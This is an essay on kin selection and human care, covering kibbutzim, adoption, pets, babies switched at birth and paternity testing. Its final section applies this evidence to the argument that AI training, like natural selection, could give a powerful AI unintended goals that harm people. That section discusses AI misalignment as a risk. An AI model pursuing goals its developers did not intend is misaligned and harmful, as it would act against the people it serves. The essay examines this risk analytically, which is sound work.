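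Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed 49 people from kibbutzim in 2012. The longer men had lived with a woman from their group, the less attractive they found the idea of sex with her, as Westermarck would expect. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, points out that the result for women went in the opposite direction. On a scale where 1 was the most wrong, participants rated sex between siblings 3.8 on average and sex between group members 8.9, though they had spent more of their childhood with the group than with their siblings. Years together cannot explain that difference. An elder child might have seen the mother with a new baby on afternoon visits, but a younger child could not have seen her with an elder sibling as a baby. The simplest explanation is that participants knew who their siblings were and had learned that sex between siblings was wrong.

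### Faces

A man can't use the maternal cue to find out whether a child is his, but he can look for a resemblance. In 2002, the psychologist Lisa DeBruine tested how people respond to resemblance, using a game played for money. She altered photographs of some supposed partners to look more like the player. Players trusted these partners more often, but were no less likely to betray them when betrayal earned more money. Hamilton's rule would predict kinder treatment in both decisions.

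In a later experiment by DeBruine, students found opposite-sex strangers who resembled them more trustworthy but less sexually attractive. Park and colleagues cite this as evidence against the idea that people just like faces similar to their own. *No increased inbreeding avoidance during the ovulatory phase of the menstrual cycle* (2022), by Holzleitner, Driebe and colleagues, including DeBruine, found that women did not avoid male relatives more around ovulation, although this might be expected because sex could then lead to pregnancy.

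In 2004 Coren Apicella and Frank Marlowe reported that men who thought their children looked like them said they invested more in them. But a man's affection for a child may also make him see more resemblance. Alexandra Alvergne and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2009 study of about 30 families in rural Senegal by having outsiders judge the resemblance. Fathers again invested more in children who resembled them. This result is harder to explain only by caregiving and living together, but the sample is small. Resemblance is also correlated with actual paternity, so some of these men may have had other reasons to doubt that a child was theirs.

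Resemblance does not seem to be enough to make adults feel like siblings. Sznycer and colleagues cite reports that brothers and sisters who grew up apart can find each other very attractive when they meet as adults.

### Being told who is kin

Sznycer and colleagues give several reasons why humans might have evolved ways to recognize kin that don't rely on language, even though most people would say they know who their relatives are because someone told them. Words such as "aunt" cover both relatives and non-relatives, and people call friends and fellow believers "brother". The people who teach a child about its family also have their own interests. For example, a mother has no genetic reason to teach her son to value his half-sister less than himself.

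That explains why children might not rely on testimony alone, but it doesn't give them a reason to ignore it. In the pooled samples, people helped siblings more if they believed them to be more closely related, even after the researchers controlled for both cues and for age gaps. Some of this effect may be due to resemblance or another unmeasured cue, since people's beliefs about their siblings are usually true. But testimony can identify relatives that the other cues would miss, such as a father's child in another town or a cousin nobody in the house has met.

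How much evidence of kinship a person needs should also depend on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a girl in a boy's camp has a one in five chance of being his full sister, and is unrelated to him if she isn't. His expected relatedness to her is 0.1, so Hamilton's rule favours helping her only if she gains more than ten times what he loses. But if he can easily find another partner, he loses very little by avoiding sex with her, and the same one in five chance could be enough to favour avoiding it. The same estimate of kinship could therefore make people avoid sex with someone without making them willing to sacrifice much for that person.

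People can therefore be sensitive to relatedness while relying on an estimate of it that is sometimes wrong. In most families a mother's care, years at home and what the parents say all identify the same people as kin, so help rises with relatedness, as it does in the studies of rescues and wills. In the dispute about human motives, Symons would expect the mistakes over half-siblings, because evolved motives respond to cues. Alexander could accept them too, provided that the cues were accurate enough in the past. The mistakes are harder to reconcile with a motive aimed at relatedness itself, because the students who were as willing to help their maternal half-siblings as their full siblings had correctly told the researchers which siblings were half and which were full.

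## Care for people and animals who are not kin

The students who were as generous to half-siblings as to full siblings were still helping relatives, but a couple who adopt a stranger's baby know that the child is not related to them. Their relatedness to the child is zero, so Hamilton's rule cannot favour the adoption if it reduces their own reproduction at all. Adoption by strangers is therefore the hardest case for the claim that care depends on relatedness.

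Adoption often reduces inclusive fitness only slightly, because a couple who cannot have children give up only the help they might have given nephews and nieces. The reduction may be larger for adopters who also have genetic children. Fletcher (2016) found that boys in low-income families got less schooling if they had an adopted sibling, especially one close in age. Boys in richer families did not, and the effects on girls were weaker.

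### Adoption within the family

Adoption is very common on many Pacific islands, and Sahlins took this as evidence that kinship there has little to do with genes. The anthropologist Joan Silk replied in *Adoption and Kinship in Oceania* (1980) that most adopted children in the societies she compared went to relatives. The adopters were often childless or older couples, and the natural parents often had more children than they could easily raise.

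Hamilton's rule can favour adopting a relative's child. Suppose a woman has more children than she can feed, and her sister takes the youngest, raising the child's chance of growing up from 40% to 80%. The aunt's relatedness to the child is 0.25, half her relatedness to her own children. The rule therefore favours the adoption unless it lowers her own children's chances of growing up by more than 20 percentage points in total.

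Silk also found signs that adopters favoured their natural children, particularly when passing on land, but this evidence is patchier. An adopted child may also have a claim on its natural parents' land, so a smaller share from the adopters need not mean less affection. In *Demography and kinship as variables of adoption in the Carolines*, Damas describes special transfers of land for adopted children on the atoll of Pingelap. People there usually adopted infants, and had a separate name for adoption by grandparents.

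On a small island nearly everyone is related, so kin could account for a high share of adoptions even if adopters ignored kinship. Testing for a preference for kin requires comparing adopters' relatedness to the child with the average relatedness of the people who might have taken the child. Chagnon made a similar comparison in his study of the axe fight. People in various societies also take in children to gain a worker, to seal an alliance with another household, or because the natural parents send gifts.

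Relatives adopt many children in rich countries too. According to a Pearson textbook, Americans adopted more than 100,000 children a year in the 1990s, and about half were relatives of the adopters. Non-relatives therefore adopted roughly one child for every 80 births. These rare adoptions provide the best evidence of how parents treat an unrelated child.

### How adoptive parents treat their children

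The sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell compared the families of about 13,000 American first-graders in *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (2007). Only 161 of the children had two adoptive parents. These couples spent more money and time on their children than any other type of family, but they were also richer, better educated and older. After the researchers allowed for such differences, adoptive couples gave about as much as couples raising their genetic children, and on most measures still gave more than single parents and stepfamilies.

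Wealth therefore explains why adoptive parents invested more than genetic parents overall, but not why they invested as much as genetic parents who were equally wealthy. If full parental care required relatedness, adoptive couples should have invested less in that second comparison.

Maltreatment is also rarer in adoptive families than their share of the population would suggest. In *Elevated risk of child maltreatment in families with stepparents*, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues (2009) collected 13,538 certified cases from all 17 Dutch child protection agencies and compared the children's families with a national sample. Families with a stepparent, single-parent families and large families were overrepresented among the cases, while adoptive families were significantly underrepresented. In the United States, adoptive parents made up 1% of the parents whom agencies recorded as maltreating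 a child in 2009, although about 2.5% of American children were adopted at the 2000 census (National Center for Health Research, *Child Abuse and Father Figures*).

A serious weakness of these comparisons is that agencies screen adopters but not genetic parents. Suppose that 4 in every 100 genetic parents would maltreat a child, compared with 8 in every 100 people who apply to adopt. If agencies turn away six of those eight, only 2 of the remaining 94 applicants would maltreat a child. Adoptive parents would then have about half the maltreatment rate of genetic parents, even though the original applicants were twice as likely as genetic parents to maltreat a child. So the Dutch result shows that selected people can raise unrelated children very safely, but it can't show that an average person would.

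Comparing adopted and genetic children within the same family avoids this problem. Kyle Gibson (2009), in *Differential parental investment in families with both adopted and genetic children*, found that American parents had invested more in the adopted children. These children had less schooling and were more likely to have been arrested, to have divorced and to have needed treatment for addiction or mental illness. Gibson concluded that parents gave them more because they needed more, not because parents preferred them.

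The adopted children's greater need makes the result harder to interpret. A mother who slightly favoured her genetic son might still spend more on an adopted son who often needed treatment, but a mother who cared only about her genes would spend nothing on him, whatever he needed. The adopted children's problems are not good evidence of poor care either. *Parental investment on adopted children* (Dienekes, 2009), a blog post on Gibson's study, lists bad experiences before adoption and inherited risks among the possible causes.

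A larger comparison had the opposite result. Gibby, Wikle and Thomas (2021), in *Adoption Status and Parental Investments*, used American time diaries covering 1,152 children and census data on 34,673 children. In families with both adopted and biological children, parents spent less time each day with the adopted ones, including less time alone with them. For about 90% of the children in the census data, either all or none of the siblings went to private school. Where only some siblings went, the adopted child was less likely to be among them.

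Gibson's study covered what parents had done over a whole upbringing, some of it in response to crises, while the time diaries recorded an ordinary day. An adopted child who arrived at six may also be less used to spending afternoons with a parent than a sibling born into the family. Still, Gibby and colleagues are probably right that selection produces part of the adoptive advantage found between families. Some preference for genetic children seems to remain, but it is small compared with the difference in risk between stepchildren and genetic children.

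Adoptive parents and stepparents are equally unrelated to their children, so relatedness can't explain the difference between them. Gibson's explanation is that adopters set out to be parents, whereas stepparents mostly set out to find a partner. If this is right, a person's strong wish for a child can be satisfied without a genetic tie. Adopters' preferences fit this explanation. Gibby and Thomas (2019), in *Adoption*, examined census data on 1.1 million American children and found that a child whose older siblings were all of one sex was more likely to be adopted. Adopted girls were more likely than adopted boys to have only brothers as older siblings. The parents who adopted a girl after having only boys apparently wanted the experience of bringing up a daughter, and an adopted daughter could provide it.

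A child's age at adoption may also matter. Holland's theory, in which early care creates the bond, predicts weaker bonds with children adopted later. However, those children have often lived through neglect or several foster homes, which could also explain a weaker bond.

### Brothers in name only

People also use family terms for unrelated adults. Monks, trade unionists and soldiers call one another "brother". In Catholic countries, a baptism creates ties between the child and its godparents, and between the godparents and the parents. In Spanish, the father and godfather call each other *compadre*, or co-father. For centuries the Church restricted marriage between people with these ties. Anthropologists call such relationships fictive kinship.

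Kin terms used for non-relatives might trigger motives that evolved for relatives, or they might only describe a bond that has other causes. Godparenthood often looks like a bond with other causes. Latin American parents have frequently chosen a landlord or employer as godparent, someone who could be useful to the family and who took on a duty to help it. The kin term makes the duty public, and both sides can honour it without feeling anything like a brother's affection.

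Soldiers can feel as close to one another as to family. *Brothers in Arms* (2014), by Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues, reports a survey of 179 Libyan revolutionaries during the 2011 war. Nearly half of the front-line fighters felt more closely bonded to their battalion than to their own families. But these men had lived together in constant danger and depended on one another to survive, which could have created the bond regardless of what they called each other.

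Experiments can test whether words that suggest kinship affect people who have no shared life. In *Nominal Kinship Cues Facilitate Altruism* (2002), Kerris Oates and Margo Wilson emailed about 3,000 strangers to ask for a small favour, and varied the sender's name. People were most likely to reply if they shared both the sender's first name and surname, particularly if the names were uncommon, and least likely if they shared neither. Sharing an uncommon surname suggests common ancestry, but sharing a first name does not, and people may simply enjoy hearing from a namesake.

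William Swann and colleagues tested the idea on patriotism in *What Makes a Group Worth Dying For?* (2014). Among people who already felt at one with their country, thinking about what its members had in common made them more willing to say they would fight and die for it. This happened whether they were reminded of shared biology or shared values, so belief in common descent was not necessary. Reminders of shared values also made them see their compatriots more as family, which statistically explained part of their willingness. Saying this to a researcher requires no sacrifice, however, so the answers may not predict what people would do.

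If calling someone "sister" activated the whole system that Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides describe, it should also reduce sexual interest in her. But members of many churches call each other brother and sister and still marry each other, with the congregation's approval. At most, kin terms seem to evoke the warmth and obligation of family life without making anyone believe that the other person is a relative.

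### Pets

People also care for pets, which are even less related to them, and spend money and years of attention on another species. The psychologist John Archer proposed in *Why Do People Love Their Pets* (1997) that pets exploit responses that evolved for human relationships, mainly those between parent and child. In *Reigning cats and dogs*, a summary of the argument, he compared pets to a beetle that lives in ant colonies. The beetle mimics the touches and smells that ants use to recognize each other, so the ants feed it. Dogs and cats have similarly benefited from human care and are now far more numerous than their wild ancestors, while their owners spend resources on them that could have gone to children or other relatives.

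The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz suggested in 1943 that a baby's large forehead, big eyes and round cheeks make adults feel protective, and that the young of other mammals have the same effect because they share these features. Later studies support this idea. Scientific American's *Why Do We Have Pets?* describes an experiment in which students worked faster and more deftly at a fiddly task with tweezers after looking at cute baby animals. Herzog (2014), in *Biology, Culture, and the Origins of Pet-Keeping*, cites a study of animal shelters in which dogs with more infant-like faces were more likely to find a home.

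Herzog nevertheless thinks that culture explains most of pet-keeping. Archer's theory seems to imply that people everywhere should dote on dogs, but they don't. Peter Gray and Sharon Young checked ethnographies of 60 societies.

| How people treated dogs | Societies (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Lived with them | 53 |
| Considered them pets | 22 |
| Regularly beat them | 13 |
| Fed them adequately and let them indoors | 7 |
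| Played with them | 3 |

Fashion also affects which animals people choose. Americans registered 2,526 Irish setter puppies in 1961 and 61,549 in 1974, and ten years later the number had fallen by 93%. Popular breeds were no better behaved than others and tended to have more inherited diseases. But fashion in breeds is weak evidence about why people love dogs, just as fashion in baby names is weak evidence about why parents love babies. The survey of 60 societies is better evidence, and suggests that an infant-like face is not enough to make people care for an animal. They also need spare food and neighbours who approve.

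Pets might increase their owners' fitness, for example by helping them attract partners. Herzog describes an experiment in which a man asked 240 women for their phone numbers, and 30% agreed when he had a dog with him, compared with 10% when he was alone. But no study has found that owners have more descendants, and the evidence that pets improve health is inconsistent.

Many people say that they keep a pet for company, and for some owners this may be the whole explanation. A widower who buys a dog because his house is too quiet can enjoy its company without seeing it as a child. According to *My Little Son, My Everything*, a 2025 study of Hungarian dog owners and parents, only 16% of owners in a national survey saw their dog as a child. Archer himself thought that pets provide an unconditional relationship that people seldom get from each other.

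Trends in the United States are poor evidence that pets mainly take the place of children. Births and pet-keeping have moved in opposite directions there, as we would expect if they did. Stewart-Williams's *In Case You Missed It…* reports that spending on pets has soared over three decades as the birth rate fell, and that people search online for cats more in states with fewer births. But incomes and many other things changed over the same period.

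*Cats, Dogs, and Babies* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had much better data, linking Taiwan's register of cats and dogs to tax records for 23 million people. After getting a dog, people became about 33% more likely to have a child than people who got one later, and the increase was concentrated among those with no children yet. Chen and colleagues think the dog serves as practice. Another possible explanation is that couples get a dog once they have settled down and are already planning a family. After a birth, people became less likely to get a dog, which could mean that the baby met the same need or that its parents had no time for a dog. Pet ownership also rose after a divorce or the death of a spouse or grown child, as one would expect if people were looking for company.

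### A misfire or a wish to look after someone

Archer's comparison with the ant and the beetle implies that love of a pet is a motive meant for kin but directed at the wrong target. One could describe adoption the same way. The anthropologist Shelly Volsche, writing in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), says instead that humans evolved a need to care for "a sentient other", and that either a child or a pet can satisfy this need.

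Both readings are compatible with the idea that a helpless infant nearby was usually a relative in the past. Hewlett notes that adoption is a regular part of hunter-gatherer life, though few researchers have studied it. If most of those adopted children were nieces, nephews and grandchildren, a readiness to take in orphans could have spread, and the same readiness now leads some people to adopt unrelated children.

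The readings differ over what the person wants. An ant feeds the beetle because it cannot tell the difference, and would presumably stop if it could, whereas adoptive parents know from the start that the child is unrelated to them. A defender of the misfire reading could answer that evolved responses often persist even when a person knows better, as when someone panics at a spider they know is harmless. But people with a phobia usually want to be rid of it, while adopters fill in forms and wait for years to get the child. Adoption by strangers may be an evolutionary misfire, in that it does nothing for the adopters' genes, but it is not a mistake about anything the parents were trying to achieve.

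Volsche's reading has difficulties too. If people just needed a dependant to care for, a dog should do as well as a baby, and most people who want a baby would disagree. Would-be parents also care where the baby comes from, since many couples adopt only after years of trying to conceive. They may want a child with their genes, but they may also want to go through a pregnancy, or to have a newborn without an agency inspecting them first. Trying to conceive before adopting is consistent with any of these wishes.

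## Do people value relatedness itself, or something that goes with it?

Parents' love for the children they already have is as hard to interpret as a couple's wish to conceive before adopting, because it may depend on the genetic tie itself or on something that usually goes with it. A mother's love for her six-year-old daughter can be read in three ways. On the cue reading, she responds to things that in the past nearly always marked a woman's own child, such as having given birth to it, nursed it and seen her own features in its face. On the person reading, those cues started her love, but she now loves this particular girl, and her love no longer depends on them. In the same way, a man may first have fallen for his wife's laugh and still love her after an illness takes it away. On the relatedness reading, the mother loves the girl as her genetic child, and if another child turned out to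 be hers instead, she would love that child and not this one.

Most of the evidence on who helps whom fits all three readings. People do more for siblings than for cousins, but siblings also provide more kinship cues, and people have usually known them longer. Stepfathers do less for a child on average than genetic fathers do, but they also missed the cues around the child's birth and often met the child late. The readings make clearly different predictions only when a parent learns that the child she raised and her genetic child are two different people.

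| Reading | Feeling for the child she raised | Feeling for her genetic child, raised elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | Love continues, unless the news itself works as a cue | Some attraction if the child looks like her |
| Person | Love continues | Curiosity, and love only once they know each other |
| Relatedness | Love fades | A strong wish to have the child back |

### Babies switched at birth

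The closest thing to this test is when a hospital sends babies home with the wrong parents. These parents also have nobody in the family to be angry with, unlike a man who learns that his wife had a child by someone else.

The French case that a court decided in 2015 began about 20 years earlier in a clinic in Cannes. *In France, a baby switch and a test of a mother's love*, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that a nurse put two naked babies in one cradle and each went to the wrong mother. Sophie Serrano, who was 18, noticed that her daughter Manon suddenly had thick hair. A nurse told her that the lights used to treat jaundice had made it grow. The other mother asked why her baby had so little hair and was told that the same lights could shorten it. Manon's skin later became darker than that of either parent. Serrano still loved her, but her partner suspected that another man was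 the father and refused to look after the girl. When the couple separated, he demanded a paternity test. When Manon was ten, the test showed that neither of them was her genetic parent.

The families met several times, found it hard to get on and stopped seeing each other. Both families preferred to keep the child they had raised. The girls also chose to stay, according to KSL's *French court*, so the outcome does not reflect only the parents' wishes.

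Serrano has described her feelings for her genetic daughter in two ways. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that she felt no particular connection with the girl, who looked like her but was a stranger. But according to The Local, she told a French newspaper that she "instinctively loved" the girl from their first meeting and had four children in her heart, though officially only three. The first account fits the "person" reading. The second suggests that the girl's looks, or knowing that the girl was her daughter, also had some effect. Neither account suggests that Serrano loved Manon less, and she said her love for Manon grew stronger after the test.

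Japanese families in the 1970s seem to have chosen differently. The director Hirokazu Kore-eda researched such cases for a film about two families with switched sons. He told Titze (2013, *In the family*) that in every case he found from about 40 years earlier, the families had exchanged the children. *産院における新生児の取り違え* (Adachi [足立], 2012), a legal commentary on switched newborns, describes a court case from Okinawa in which two families discovered the mistake after six years and exchanged the children. The court, ruling in 1979, called this the usual solution.

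Before handing the children over, the Okinawan families visited each other so that the children could get used to their genetic parents. Afterwards, they took each child back to its former home at least once a week. According to the ruling, they did this to keep the children emotionally steady and help them settle. The visits may also have let the adults go on seeing a child they loved.

These exchanges are the best support for the view that people value relatedness itself, but custom could explain them too. Kore-eda thinks Japanese attitudes have changed since then, and said he and many others would now feel uneasy about exchanging children. If he is right, a fixed evolved preference for genetic children cannot be the whole explanation. But his belief is largely untested, because the Japanese switches that later reached the courts were discovered when the people switched were over 45.

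In one of those later cases, a man born in 1958 learned from a DNA test in 2004 that he was not related to his parents. Adachi reports that the parents and son sued the hospital together and looked for the son's genetic parents and the parents' genetic son. They wanted to find their genetic relatives without giving each other up. Tokyo's government also searched, under a court order, but could not identify the birth parents (Asahi Shimbun's *68年前の赤ちゃん取り違え、生みの親は確認できず 都が調査報告書* (2026)).

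In another case, a couple raised a boy who had been switched at birth in 1953, and died without knowing it. Their three younger sons fell out with him over their father's care and the estate, and asked a court to declare that he was not the couple's child. The Tokyo High Court refused in 2010, partly because he had lived as their son for decades, and said the couple would probably have adopted him if they had known. In 2013 another Tokyo court awarded damages of five million yen for each parent. According to Ishimatsu (石松) in *新生児の取り違えと民法166条*, it reasoned that people naturally want to give unconditional love to a child because it is their own flesh and blood. Both courts had to guess how the couple would have felt, and their guesses are compatible, since the couple might have kept the son they raised and still felt the loss of their biological son.

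The table lists cases in which the children were still young enough to exchange.

| Place | Age when the families found out | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 3 months | Exchanged |
| Třebíč, Czech Republic | about 9 months | Exchanged gradually |
| Sicily, Italy | 3 | A court returned each girl to her genetic parents, and the families stayed close |
| Virginia, United States | 3 | Both girls stayed where they were, but one mother also sought custody of her genetic daughter |
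| Okinawa, Japan | 6 | Exchanged, with weekly visits |
| Cannes, France | 10 | Both families kept the child they had raised |
| Ural Mountains, Russia | 12 | Both families kept the child they had raised |

Families who discovered a switch at birth exchanged babies but kept older children, with mixed results for ages in between. We would expect this if people value the particular child they raised rather than relatedness itself, since attachment takes time to grow. However, older children can also refuse to go. *Families of Russian Girls Switched at Birth Get $100,000 Each* (Hasan and James, 2011) reports that the two 12-year-olds said they did not want to leave the mothers who had raised them. Their families thought of using the compensation to bring the girls closer together, or even into one home.

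Other cases fit the pattern less well. In Assam, India, a mother suspected after a week that her baby had been switched, but when a DNA test confirmed it, each couple wanted to keep the child they had taken home. In London in 1954, two mothers agreed to keep the babies they had, but changed their minds after a few days, swapped the babies for a 24-hour trial and then made the swap permanent. Two South African families kept the boys they had raised, but at 15 one of the boys moved in with his genetic mother.

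Keeping the child is also weaker evidence against fitness-seeking than it first appears. A woman whose genetic daughter is thriving across town gains little for her genes by taking her back, since another family is already paying for her upbringing. Each family also has a reason to treat the other's child well while the other family is raising theirs. But Serrano went on loving Manon, the unrelated child, and spending freely on her after the families had lost touch, which a fitness-seeker would not do.

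These cases are rare, and the known ones are far from a representative sample. In France, Virginia and the Urals, a dispute over paternity or child support revealed the switch, and in the Czech case friends had teased a man that the baby was not his. Known cases therefore probably include too many children who looked unlike their parents and too many suspicious fathers. Reporters also prefer dramatic stories, and families suing a hospital have a reason to emphasise what they lost. Ancestry tests now reveal more switches, but often when the people switched are in their seventies and their parents can no longer choose between them.

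A mistake at an Israeli fertility clinic separated genes from pregnancy as well. In 2022 a woman learned in her thirtieth week that the fetus she was carrying was not related to her or her husband. She still wanted to keep the baby, and did. Testing later identified the genetic parents, who also wanted the girl, and in 2024 a family court ruled in their favour. The genetic parents had neither carried nor raised her, so something other than an existing bond must have motivated them. It could have been the genetic tie itself, or the belief that a child from their embryo was rightfully theirs.

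### Men who learn that a child is not theirs

Far more men discover that a child is not theirs than families discover a switched baby. Studying these men could show how many stay close to the child, and whether they are more likely to stay close to a ten-year-old than to a one-year-old. Researchers do not yet seem to have followed a sample of them for long enough to find out. The Albuquerque men described earlier only had doubts about whether the child was theirs, and those doubts were hard to separate from their anger at the mother.

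Good evidence on whether fathers want to know if their children are biologically theirs comes from *Uncertainty about paternity* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2024), which surveyed representative samples of about 1,000 adults each in Germany and Spain.

| | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess at the share of fathers who are mistaken about being the father | 10% | 20% |
| Fathers who had ordered a DNA test | 4% | 4–5% |
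| Childless men who said they would order one if they had a child | 38% | 33% |

A man who cared mainly about relatedness, and thought that one father in ten wrongly believed he was the biological father, should want a cheap paternity test before spending 18 years raising a child. Few fathers get one, perhaps because they would go on raising the child whatever the result.

Other explanations are possible. A man may think that many fathers are mistaken without believing that his own wife has been unfaithful. Asking for a test can also harm a marriage, since 25% of the Spanish mothers and 13% of the German mothers said they would refuse or threaten to leave. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero argue that men avoid testing because they expect to regret it. In support, they found that men who had bought optional insurance, who tend to be cautious, were less likely to want to know. A man could fear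 that regret because he values the genetic tie and dreads losing it, or because he expects bad news to spoil his love for the child. The survey does not show which reading is right, though it is hard to reconcile with fathers who put relatedness above everything else.

The few individual stories do little to answer this question. Serrano's partner withdrew from Manon on suspicion alone, years before the test. *Framing the utility and potential pitfalls of relationship and identity DNA testing* describes a man who applied to bring his child to the United States. A required DNA test showed that he was not the father, and an adviser described him as "dumbfounded". The authorities then refused the application, so unless he adopted the child, he had little legal chance to act on whatever he still felt.

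A proper study would recruit men before they got their paternity test results, record how long each had lived with the child, and compare men who learned they were not the father with equally suspicious men who learned they were. Fathers of switched babies would be a useful second comparison, though there are very few of them. They also learn that the child is not genetically theirs, but no affair was involved, so comparing them with the men whose tests ruled them out might show how much of the response is anger at the mother.

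### A healthier child without the parents' DNA

In the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky gave Patel a thought experiment meant to separate the wish for children from the wish to pass on genes. Someone trustworthy offers to replace all the DNA in your future children with a different material that ages more slowly. The change would make them a bit smarter, more cheerful and much healthier, and they would still be similar to you. Yudkowsky predicted that many people who want children would accept, because the offer gives them more of what they want from having children.

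Patel replied that copying genes into another material would still count as copying them. Yudkowsky answered that the information would not survive either, because the offer involved a total rewrite. Patel then predicted that most people would refuse. Yudkowsky thought they would refuse only because the idea sounds strange, and asked what they would do if all their friends had already accepted. Patel admitted that he would accept for his own children, but did not think most people were like him.

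Patel wanted to rely on the fact that people have so far kept having genetic children. Yudkowsky objected that nobody has yet offered them everything else they want from children without the DNA. He is right that a choice between a genetic child and no child cannot show which part of having a child people value, but this also leaves his own prediction untested. Patel could have pointed out that fertile couples can already use sperm or eggs from a donor screened for good health, and hardly any do. However, the improvement is far smaller than in Yudkowsky's offer, and a donor brings a third person into the family.

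One commenter on the interview defended a version of Patel's first reply, arguing that selection acts on information that replicates and that DNA is only the molecule that happens to carry it. On this view, if the new material lets the child survive and reproduce as well as before, everything relevant to evolution remains, even if the original sequence is gone.

This is correct if the offer preserves the parents' versions of their genes in a new material. Relatedness would then be unchanged, so accepting the offer wouldn't show whether people value it. It is wrong about a total rewrite, because a healthy child with none of its parents' versions does no more to spread them than a stranger's healthy child does. But Yudkowsky also promises that the children will still be similar to their parents, which complicates his test. A mother who accepts because her son will still have her nose and her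 temper cares about passing on something of herself, even if it isn't her genes. A better test would vary resemblance and genetic information separately.

Nate Soares, who has worked with Yudkowsky, asked whether parents would feel that nearly everything they valued about their children had been destroyed if the children decided to give up their genomes and continue in silicon. He expected most parents to go on loving them. His question is about love that has already formed, whereas Yudkowsky's offer is about which child someone would choose to have. A father could refuse Yudkowsky's offer because he wants a genetic child, yet love his daughter just as much after she gave up her genes.

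One mother replied that a move to silicon would be fine, but a break in the continuity of the information in the genome would not. She said that during her first pregnancy she had come to see herself as part of an organism that spans generations. Another commenter thought this timing counted against her view. Someone who had always valued the spread of her genes would already have felt the same way about her cousins and their children, though less strongly, so a feeling that starts with a pregnancy looks more like a response to a cue.

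### What someone would pay for relatedness

Parents can value relatedness without valuing it above all else, just as someone can value living near the sea and give up some money or comfort for it, but not everything. Some fertility patients pay for treatment because they want a genetic child, which is one sign that many people would pay something for relatedness.

Being willing to pay something for a genetic child is still very different from maximising inclusive fitness. An unrelated child adds nothing to a parent's inclusive fitness, so someone who cared only about fitness would refuse Yudkowsky's offer however healthy the child was. They would also keep paying for a tenth genetic child, and an eleventh. Even the fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm to treat patients fell short of this. A commenter noted that none of the doctors he had read about seemed to have paid surrogate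 mothers to have more of the doctor's children, although a doctor's savings could have covered a dozen.

Researchers could use a choice experiment to measure how much people value a genetic tie itself. They would describe pairs of possible children and ask people which they would rather have, varying the genetic tie, the child's health, its resemblance to the parents, who carries the pregnancy, whether anyone else would know, and the cost. With enough answers, they could use a statistical model to estimate how much of one feature people would give up for another.

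Suppose that, with everything else equal, people valued a full genetic tie as much as £20,000 or an eight-percentage-point reduction in the risk of serious childhood illness. They would then choose a genetic child with a 10% risk over an unrelated child with a 5% risk, but would switch if the unrelated child's risk were 1%. They would refuse a donor who offered slightly better health, as Patel might expect, but accept an offer as generous as Yudkowsky's.

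A simpler method would adapt the risk test that Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero used. They offered people a choice between an even chance of winning 100 euros and a sure sum, which they raised in steps from 20 to 70 euros until the person took it. A researcher could make the unrelated child healthier in steps until the respondent chose that child. Someone who never switched would be putting relatedness above any health advantage offered.

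Intermediate ties would help to show what people are paying for. If a woman's sister donates the egg, the woman's relatedness to the child is 0.25 instead of 0.5. If she valued this tie about half as much as a full one, she would seem to be responding to relatedness itself. If she valued it almost as much, she may mainly want a child who belongs to the family. If she would pay almost nothing for a genetic tie once the child looked like her and nobody else would know the difference, resemblance and other people's opinions probably explained most of what she had been willing to pay.

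People's answers about imaginary children may not match what they would do, just as far fewer fathers had ordered a paternity test than childless men said they would. Researchers should also ask people who are about to make a real choice, such as whether to use a donor, and then check what they chose.

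## What the kin evidence does to the argument from evolution to AI

Yudkowsky's offer of healthier children without their parents' DNA was part of an argument about AI that compares training to natural selection. Selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet people came to want other things. Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some measure of what they want, but the AI may also end up with other aims. If it later becomes much more powerful than people, it could harm them by pursuing those aims.

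Yudkowsky and Soares gave this argument its best-known recent form in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, lists some of the book's examples from human evolution, including contraception, ice cream and the sweetener sucralose. It would have been hard to predict that creatures selected to find energy-rich food would make a sweetener with almost no energy. The book concludes that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict".

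### Three claims about human values

Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, complained that people who discuss this argument run several claims together. Evidence about families affects them differently.

| Claim | Soares's position in 2022 | What the kin evidence does |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do not maximise their fitness | Holds it | Supports it |
| Human values are unrelated to fitness | Does not rely on it | Counts against it |
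| An AI that cared about human good as people care about fitness would be disastrous | Holds it | Cannot settle it |

To support the claim that humans do not maximise their fitness, Soares imagined an offer to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with mechanical reasoning. The reasoning would do the same useful work better, such as leading you to safe places with plenty of food, and you would be no less attractive to partners. Someone who wanted only to spread their genes would accept, but Soares would refuse and expected readers to feel the same. He conceded that no small change to human psychology is likely to raise fitness dramatically, because selection should already have found it. But this concession is about how well people's motives serve fitness, and motives could serve fitness very well without being aimed at it at all.

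Yudkowsky's early essay *Thou Art Godshatter* argues that women past childbearing who cared only about fitness would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they became a net burden. The Finnish records suggest that some very old grandmothers did lower a baby's chances of survival, but old women generally want to go on living, and their families want them to. Parents who leave equal shares to a childless daughter and a daughter with four children do not maximise their fitness either.

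The kin evidence counts much more strongly against the claim that human values are unrelated to fitness. People give more to siblings than to nephews and more to nephews than to cousins, and they spend years raising children, most of whom carry their genes. Defenders of the argument from evolution can accept this. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a critique, quotes a statement that most people don't care about genetic fitness "in the deep sense" and care instead about proxies, including family and children. Children are a good proxy, so a parent who loves them will usually do a lot that helps pass on their genes, without caring about the genes themselves. This is why Soares could say that people's love for their children contradicts neither of his claims.

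### Whether selection makes motives predictable

The kin evidence is more of a problem for the book's claim about prediction. Daly and Wilson used kin selection theory to predict that stepchildren would be at greater risk, and they were right, though the size of the effect is disputed. Hanson similarly suspects that past selection or training reveals something about what a creature will want.

However, Daly and Wilson had known human families all their lives. Someone who knew only Hamilton's rule might have predicted that parents would care for their young, but probably not that they would keep a switched baby after learning the truth, or that people would dote on dogs. The theory predicts behaviour best in circumstances like those in which the motives evolved. An AI much more powerful than people would be in circumstances very unlike those it was trained in.

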